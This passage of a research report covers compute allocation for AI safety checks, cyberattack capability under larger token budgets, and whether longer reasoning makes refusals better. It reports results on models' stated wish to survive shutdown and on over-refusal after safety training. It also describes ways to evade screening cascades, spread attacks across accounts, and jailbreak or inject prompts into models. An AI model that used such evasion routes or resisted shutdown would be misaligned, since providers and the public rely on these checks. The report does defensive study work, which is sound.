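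The first screen flags 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, and all 50,900 go on to the second, more compute-intensive screen. That screen catches 855 (90%) of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 500 (1%) of the harmless ones. The first screen uses as much compute as 10,000 answers and the second as much as 25,450. Together they use about 3.5% of the compute needed for a million answers.

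| | Cascade | Costly screen on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the costly screen reads | 50,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 855 | 900 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | 9,990 |
| Cost as a share of answering | 3.5% | 50% |

A request's chance of being harmful rises from 0.1% to 1.9% if the low-compute screen flags it, and falls to about one in 19,000 if it doesn't. Running the high-compute screen on the unflagged requests too would catch 45 more harmful ones. For each extra one caught, it would block another 211 harmless requests and use as much compute as 10,300 answers, which is about $250 at the 2.4 cents of the earlier short answer. That wouldn't be worthwhile for stopping petty fraud, but it might be for stopping a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

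The results also depend on the base rate, which is the share of requests that are harmful. When 1,000 requests per million are harmful, 63% of the requests the cascade blocks are harmful. If only ten per million are harmful, the same two screens catch eight or nine of them and still block 500 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. Blocking is then worthwhile only if each catch prevents more than 58 times the harm that a wrongful refusal does. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that the best threshold for forensic evidence in court likewise varies with the share of suspects who are guilty.

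The formula for c left out wrongful refusals. A provider can reduce them by making a screen less sensitive, but the screen then misses more harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) presents a method that lets an operator control this trade-off by setting a limit on either wrongful refusals or missed harm.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades in machine learning to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. Google's version has two thresholds and sends requests that score between them to a more compute-intensive language model, so widening the gap uses more compute. Anthropic's cascade, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), sends about 10% of traffic to its second stage. Its first stage can raise more false alarms because a flag there leads to another check instead of a refusal.

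But the second, more compute-intensive screen can't recover anything the first one misses. In the example, this limits the cascade to 950 catches even if the second screen is perfect. *WebOverlay* (2026), which is about detecting pop-ups on web pages, found that a first screen that halved the traffic to the stronger model lost about a third of the pop-ups, and it recommended running the stronger model on every page. Unfamiliar threats are a particular problem. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested first screens on a kind of web attack that was missing from their training data. The strong model flagged 99% of the attacks on its own, but only 79% with one first screen in front of it and 19% with another.

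### Withholding and repeated attempts

Suppose a provider uses withholding, and its weakened model completes a dangerous task correctly 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. At 2.4 cents each, 300 attempts cost about $7. With full compute, the model might have succeeded 10% of the time, and the attacker would have needed 29 attempts to reach the same 95%. Withholding compute therefore makes the attacker send about ten times as many requests. If each request uses a tenth of the compute, the total bill hardly changes.

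A cap on compute per request therefore does little without a cap per account, and the account cap has to be low. By the formula in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), one more attempt after k failures adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success, where p is now the chance per attempt, so the earliest attempts add the most. Reducing the cap from 300 attempts to 200 leaves the attacker an 87% chance, while reducing it to ten leaves just under 10%. Ten accounts with ten attempts each give the attacker the same chance as one account with 100, so the cap's effect depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account.

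Three hundred attempts would produce only about three correct answers, so the attacker must also be able to recognise them. Someone attacking software can often test each answer in seconds, but a laboratory procedure might take weeks to test. Withholding therefore probably gives more protection in biology than in cybersecurity.

In practice, repeated attempts succeed less often on average than the formula predicts. In tests by He and colleagues, a model solved 14.2% of software tasks in one attempt and 37.0% in eight, whereas the formula predicts about 71% for eight independent attempts if every task has the same chance of success. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because some problems have almost no chance of being solved, even though the formula holds for each problem separately. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every dangerous task has a 1% chance,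 or that one task in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. Repeating attempts greatly raises the success rate in the first case and doesn't change it in the second, so a provider needs to test individual dangerous tasks many times.

The arithmetic also applies to all of a provider's users together. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but will happen about 1,000 times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the provider has tested.

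A cap can vary rather than being one fixed number for everyone. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for whole agent tasks, because an agent can do damage through a series of steps that are each allowed, such as restarting a service over and over. It caps tool calls and tokens, each at the level that 95% of harmless past tasks stayed under. On the hardest of four tests, the full system, which also enforces the user's explicit instructions, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. One harmless task in twenty would exceed each limit, so crossing one only makes the agent pause and reconsider.

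Spreading an attack over many accounts also makes it harder to detect. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught such attacks only a fifth as often as ordinary ones. The paper's alternative groups similar requests from different accounts and uses a language model to examine suspicious groups. It detected the attacks about 30% earlier, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

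### When a check makes the user wait

Compute is only part of the cost of a check, because the user may have to wait for it. A check that needs only the request can run while the model prepares its answer. If the provider holds back the text until the check finishes, then

delay = check time − time to the first word, or zero if the check finishes first

Suppose the first word of a response normally appears after one second and the last after ten. The screen that uses less compute takes 0.1 seconds, and the one that uses more takes three seconds.

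| When the checks run | First word if the cheap screen doesn't flag the request | First word if it does and the costly screen clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | 1.1 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Alongside the model | 1 second | 3.1 seconds |
| After the full answer | 10.1 seconds | 13.1 seconds |

Running the checks alongside the model wastes compute on answers that the provider then blocks, but these are only 0.14% of all answers in the cascade example. If the model reasons for 30 seconds before its first word, even the compute-heavy screen adds no delay.

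The longest waits come from checks that need to read the whole answer. *Exstill* describes such a check for OpenAI's GPT-5, where a reasoning model decides whether the user can see a response. The alternative is to screen the answer as it appears, so the user waits less but may read part of a dangerous answer before the provider stops it. In the example, if the provider shows text while the compute-heavy screen is still running, a user could see about 115 of the answer's 500 tokens. That hardly matters if the dangerous part is a long computer program, but it could matter a great deal if it is a single number. For an agent, the check only has to finish before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

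The best amount of checking also depends on how long the user has to wait. While a check fits within the time before the first word of the response, the penalty for extra compute is λ. Beyond that point, the penalty is λ plus the user's lost time, so many requests should get exactly as much checking as fits, and only the riskiest should make the user wait. A cascade makes few users wait. In tests by Brown and colleagues, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

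### Correlated errors, unknown harms and users who adapt

The two screens in the cascade probably make similar mistakes. Both might flag a biology teacher's question about anthrax, for example. If the cheap screen flags every harmless request that the costly screen would wrongly flag, the cascade blocks 9,990 harmless requests instead of 500. It still saves compute, but it blocks as many harmless requests as the costly screen would alone. Shared misses do less damage, because a harmful request gets through if either screen misses it. The cascade catches 900 harmful requests if the costly screen would also miss everything the cheap screen misses, and 850 if the two never miss the same request.

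Correlation is a bigger problem for the exponential formula, which assumes that extra checking keeps finding what earlier checking missed. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists correlated gains among the limits of such allocation models. Suppose a checker can't detect 10% of harmful requests however long it runs. For the request with $10,000 of expected loss, the formula gives a remaining expected harm of 0.43 cents, but about $1,000 would remain, and more compute for the same checker wouldn't reduce it.

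Nobody knows H precisely either, but under the exponential formula even large errors in it cost little. Overestimating H tenfold wastes about 0.6 cents on a request, after allowing for the extra harm prevented. Underestimating it tenfold loses about 2.9 cents, so a provider in doubt does better to guess high. Scoring a dangerous request so low that it gets no check is a much more expensive mistake. For the $100 fraud request, it would save 4.4 cents and leave the whole $100 at risk.

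Attackers can learn where that cut-off is and write requests that fall below it. Airport security has the same problem, so *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) plans for an adversary who watches how screeners divide their effort, rather than for the average passenger. Attackers' adaptation can also help the defender. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models defenders who mostly search the types of people who would make the most reliable attackers, which leads attackers to send less reliable people. Heavy checks on a provider's strongest model might similarly push attackers towards a weaker one, and the count of caught requests wouldn't include that benefit.

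Random checks make the cut-off harder to exploit. If the provider ran the compute-heavy screen on 1% of unflagged requests, overhead in the cascade example would rise by about half a percentage point. Each disguised request would have only a 0.9% chance of detection, but repeated attempts would add to the attacker's risk, and someone who sent 300 would have a 93% chance of being caught at least once. This works only if the compute-heavy screen can detect disguised requests.

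The provider could also make random checks more often on suspicious accounts, though not in full proportion to their risk scores. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press considers a screener who is looking for one guilty person and keeps no record of who has already been cleared. If person i is guilty with probability pᵢ and each check falls on that person with probability qᵢ, finding the guilty person takes on average the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ checks. Checking people in proportion to their risk makes every term equal to one, so the total is the size of the population, the same as if the screener ignored risk. The average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so someone nine times as likely to be guilty is checked three times as often, an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*. A provider does keep records and can avoid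 rechecking the same harmless accounts, so it can focus more on high-risk accounts than Press's screener, though it has to allow for an attacker later stealing an account it has cleared.

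## Experiments on whether more compute makes models more dangerous

Withholding compute from a risky request reduces harm only if the extra compute would have made the model more dangerous. The most direct test is to vary how much compute the same model can use and measure how often it completes a harmful task. The clearest results are for cyberattacks, where extra compute helps a great deal.

### Token budgets and cyberattacks

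Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to use large budgets. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly made tests more expensive. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60.

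The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so a provider would have to cut the budget a lot to lower the success rate much. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If its success rate rises evenly with each doubling, halving the larger budget would only lower the rate to about 25%.

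A later and larger AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a security weakness to retrieve hidden text. Each model attempted each task five times. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

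AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons. Here, a model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that horizons at a fixed budget were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so cutting an attacker's tokens by a factor of 20 might be like giving them a model about a year older.

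The Last Ones is a longer test, in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest model, which probably couldn't get any further, and Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

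These budgets cover a whole agent task, so the experiments don't show whether lowering the reasoning effort on each request would have the same effect. An attacker could try to get around a cap on the whole task by using a second account. AISI's software kept long runs going by replacing the earlier history with a summary, and an attacker could paste such a summary into a new session. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress in the same system.

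### Why some tasks gain more than others

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared the largest budget that evaluators usually allow with a bigger one.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain | Where gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, 12 problems) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points | Later for newer models, most of which were still improving at 10 million |
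| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points | After 64,000, and for some models beyond 5 million |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points | Beyond 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points | Varies by model |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points | Before 16,000 |

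The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where multiplying a tiny usual budget by more than 600 produced almost no gain.

AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a server can run an exploit, see that it fails, read the error and try something else. Extra tokens give it more attempts and more information about what went wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools for checking answers, letting them answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when testers didn't.

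Feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. On the first two, this may be because models could already test their work by running code. They couldn't run code on HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the automated grader or test setup may have hidden improvements.

Extra compute may also help attackers more than investigators. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored completed runs as if each had stopped at a lower budget. On Cybench, a set of attack tasks, success rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, where a model investigates attacks by searching security logs, a higher budget brought no meaningful improvement, often because the agent had already missed a key clue and kept searching in the wrong place. This comparison uses only one benchmark of each kind. Defenders also look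 for flaws in their own software, which is much the same work as the attack tasks, so a cap on that work would slow them too.

HealthBench is the closest of these tests to biology, though giving medical advice is very different from working with a pathogen. Longer runs didn't help, but splitting the budget among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%. However, the study used doctors' scoring criteria to identify the best answer. The models couldn't reliably judge their own work, and often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Someone planning a biological attack might have to rely on slow laboratory tests to find the best answer.

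If dangerous biology tasks resemble those in HealthBench, limiting tokens would reduce the danger only a little, because the model's short answers would already be nearly as good as its best ones. Switching to a weaker model could reduce it more. In cybersecurity, limiting tokens alone can remove a lot of capability. Some biology tasks, such as design work in which software can score each candidate molecule, might behave more like cybersecurity.

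### How much training inference can replace

An attacker whose provider withholds compute could switch to a smaller open-weight model and run it for longer. Whether this works depends on how much extra inference it takes to make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could cut training compute by a factor of ten. Ord later gave a matching estimate that ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the training compute.

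More recent data give a similar result. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best scores of models with different amounts of training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300, or one-fourteenth as many. By that ratio, ten times the inference is worth about seven times the training. Ruiloba Portilla gives a less favourable ratio of about 25 to 1, which doesn't match these token counts but is within the older range.

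A ratio of tokens also understates how well inference can replace training, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the models with less training had a third as many parameters, using 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times as many operations. But the comparison uses different models rather than one model at several budgets, so better training methods could explain some of the difference.

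How well inference compute substitutes for training compute also varies by task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on harder benchmarks, so extra inference compute may be a poor substitute for training compute on the long, difficult tasks that worry governments most.

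*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of weaker models matching or beating stronger ones. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the models named here. The results show that rankings on some benchmarks can change when compute budgets change, but they don't show that a small model can carry out a long cyberattack. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning, depending on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

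The substitution has limits, because in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, gains shrank and eventually stopped as models used more tokens. Later releases could generally use more tokens before gains stopped.

### Is the model still the main constraint?

A common objection to concern about inference compute is that the base model, the model as training left it, still determines what an attacker can do. Tests that give different models the same budget support this for the hardest tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each model had 300 turns to exploit each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose for 21 of the flaws. No other model did this for any flaw with the same software. In a second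 test with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, succeeded on 15.

Open-weight models have also fallen behind on equal budgets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, the stall suggests that more tokens alone wouldn't have helped much.

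Price makes the comparison less clear. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model. But AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens, so its tests don't show whether DeepSeek would get further with billions.

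The objection is overstated if it means that budgets hardly matter. AISI found that one recent model's time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra compute than older ones, so better training makes inference compute more useful to an attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model remains important, and argue that rules for models need to be combined with rules for the systems and companies that use those models.

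Switching a risky request to a weaker model can therefore remove abilities that none of the tested budgets restored. Capping tokens on a strong model can also help, but the cap would have to fall as models improve. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and needed a larger budget for the sixth. A cap low enough to prevent these attacks would also stop many harmless programming tasks, since AISI estimates that an hour of skilled human work in cybersecurity or programming takes an agent millions of tokens.

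GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continued this trend. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Its successful runs would also cost much less than Sol's if both models had the same price per token. Irregular didn't report how the results changed with the budget.

### From capability tests to real misuse

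The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. Its designers made sure there was a way through the network. On a real network, each extra attempt could alert someone, so an agent that needs 50 million tokens of trial and error may do much worse than it does in the test. RAND recommends including active defenders in future tests.

Irregular's challenges are more realistic because they use current products without planted flaws. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. This rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit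 new flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

A simple test setup could also make models look less dangerous than they are. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple, general setup for every model and describe their results as a lower bound, since a skilled attacker could build better software around the model. Testers in the joint British and American assessment switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results apply to an attacker who has already found a way past those safeguards.

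None of these experiments measures how many people would attempt an attack, or how often a lack of compute stops them. A criminal who can't get into a company's network gains little from a model that needs that access to start. One who already has a stolen password might need only a short script, which a model could write with very little compute.

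## Experiments on whether more compute makes answers safer

One way to check a request more carefully is to let the model that will answer it reason for longer. This makes answers safer only if longer reasoning helps the model recognise what it should refuse, and doesn't just make it better at tasks like the cyberattacks in the previous section. Experiments show that longer reasoning helps with some kinds of request and does little for others.

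### OpenAI's tests of o1

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied how much reasoning they requested and how hard the attacker tried, measured, for example, by the number of attempts. They did not train the models against the attacks in the tests.

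Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked block of text, where the attacker tried to push it towards a particular wrong answer. In another, it answered questions using web pages to which the attacker had added instructions (prompt injection). For a given amount of attacker effort, the share of attacks that succeeded usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

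Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's rules. They combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions and scored the models on the worst tenth of their responses to each question. More reasoning almost always improved these scores. But an automated attacker that could learn from its failures and try again succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

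Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a general question that OpenAI's rules allowed the model to answer. The automated grader still counted the answer as a successful attack because it was relevant to the original question. The laboratory technician's question about droplets is ambiguous in the same way.

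Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Roughly doubling the number of attempts is a modest obstacle for an attacker who can automate them. When the testers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three.

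At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, though a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues briefly make the case for extra checking. They point out that developers can change inference compute after training, and so could use more of it for reasoning about safety when the stakes are high.

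### Training a model to reason about written rules

OpenAI trained its o-series models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. Earlier methods used written rules only to produce or grade training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from those examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI gives this model prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects its reasoning and answers. A second model that can see the rules filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with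 the second model rewarding answers that follow the rules.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Doing better on both is important because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse at the other. But the four models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about each request rather than from training, which a provider needs to know when choosing a reasoning budget.

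### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting a model off at its budget and prompting it to continue if it stopped early. They checked the final answers and, separately, whether the written reasoning contained anything an attacker might want. The table gives examples of how the share of attacks that models resisted changed as the budget rose.

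| Attack | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The results for final answers are consistent with OpenAI's. Longer reasoning helped where the model had clear instructions, such as to ignore commands in a document, but made little difference when requests were harmful.

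The written reasoning became less safe because a longer text gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each token independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing something dangerous, the total chance would be 0.1% for 100 tokens and about 15% for 16,000. The damage depends on the attack. Someone who injects an instruction wants the model to act on it, so they gain little if the model only mentions it while reasoning. But an attacker can use a password or weapon instructions just as well if they appear in the reasoning instead of the answer.

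Hiding the reasoning removes much of this danger but not all. Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models can also use tools while they reason, and hiding the reasoning doesn't undo what they do with those tools. In a simulation of tool use, Phi-4-reasoning avoided all unsafe actions with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of them with 8,000.

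### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks designed to find out when longer reasoning reduces accuracy. In some runs they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

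In one task, models answered a trivial counting question surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. When Gema and colleagues asked Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the runs where it chose how long to reason. Those runs are weaker evidence that length caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. The same doubt applies to the longest 5% of cases in OpenAI's tests.

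Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety. On questions about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71%. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4's output often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real, and answering a multiple-choice question about shutdown is very different from helping someone cause harm.

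The counting task is more relevant to compute allocation because agents often read long documents with a lot of irrelevant text. A provider that raised the reasoning effort on every such request might make some answers worse. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety at a range of reasoning lengths.

### Training models to choose how long to reason

A provider could also train a model to reason longer only when a request needs it. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, including harmless prompts that look dangerous. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the model's reasoning deteriorated and it refused harmless requests too.

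The finished model used an average of 290 reasoning tokens on requests for hate speech, which are usually easy to judge, and 457 on requests for advice that it might not be qualified to give. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, the difference would cost about two-thirds of a cent. The model achieved a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than some eight-billion-parameter Llama models.

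Longer reasoning explains only part of this success. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without reasoning worked better than training a model to imitate examples of reasoning. Their method also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart in the model's internal state before it began to reason. When they trained on a larger share of harmful prompts, the model became safer but reasoned less and refused more.

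*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties the amount of reasoning more directly to a rating of each prompt. The rating has three levels, for plain requests, indirect ones such as role-play, and complex ones that involve code or several steps. During training, a judge model rewards safety reasoning that suits the level and gives no reward for too little or too much. A plain request for a bomb recipe therefore gets less reasoning than a complicated harmless request. Wei and colleagues call their method "risk-aware", but the rating measures how hard the harm is to recognise and ignores how severe it would be. That is sensible if the aim is to use compute where it changes the decision.

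They also found that a longer response to a difficult prompt may contain little reasoning about safety. An untrained Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote an average of 1,096 reasoning tokens for the most complex attacks and 371 for the simplest. But a smaller share of its reasoning on the complex attacks was about safety, and 58% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 9% of the simplest. A provider that only raises the token budget may get more reasoning about how to do the task.

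In tests by Wei and colleagues, RAPO cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B from 62.3% to 7.4%. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model didn't answer rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. On the smaller Qwen model, 22.3% of the jailbreaks still worked after training with rewards for the answer alone, and adding the reward for suitable reasoning cut this to 15.8%.

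*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) retested RAPO on four models with deliberately difficult prompts and got much worse results.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after RAPO | Harmless requests refused, before and after RAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 34.7% | 6.0%, 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 17.7% | 21.2%, 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 55.4% | 38.5%, 53.4% |
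| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.0% | 44.9%, 67.5% |

RAPO made the first two models safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and made the other two worse in both respects. Other methods had similar problems. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a model on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself. It reports an average of 4.50% for Qwen3-8B across three measures of harmful answers and one of unnecessary refusals, so unnecessary refusals can't have exceeded 18%. With the harder prompts of Ri and colleagues, unnecessary refusals rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

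*SafeThinker* (2026) describes a system that rates the risk of each request as it arrives and uses stronger defences if the request looks dangerous. As in any cascade, an attack can avoid the deeper reasoning if the first check confidently rates it as harmless.

### Newer models and early decisions

Ri and colleagues also found that whether their four models would refuse was largely determined before the models wrote any reasoning. A simple classifier predicted the outcome from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

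Some requests are easy to judge, so later reasoning can still be useful even if a decision can be predicted early. But turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome did change, reasoning made three of the four models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point didn't help either. All four models are fairly small, so larger ones might make better use of reasoning.

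*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in frontier models. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the models' reasoning mostly stayed safe throughout. When it became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too, with little sign of self-correction.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning was more useful. They split 100 harmful requests into fragments, scattered the fragments through long documents and asked 15 models a neutral question that required combining them. With documents of 64,000 tokens, the models responded safely to 95% of harmful requests that appeared whole, but only 40–45% of those in fragments. GPT-5.2 did best overall, responding safely to 75–82%.

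Raising the reasoning effort led to more refusals, particularly with longer documents and more complex combinations of fragments, though it used more compute and some unsafe answers remained. Fu and colleagues analysed the written reasoning and think refusals rose partly because the models got better at recognising harmful intent. A higher refusal rate alone doesn't prove this, since GPT-OSS-20B also refused more harmless requests when it reasoned. But reasoning could plausibly matter more here, because a model can't recognise the harm until it has put the fragments together.

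The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would use extra reasoning better.

### Why the results conflict

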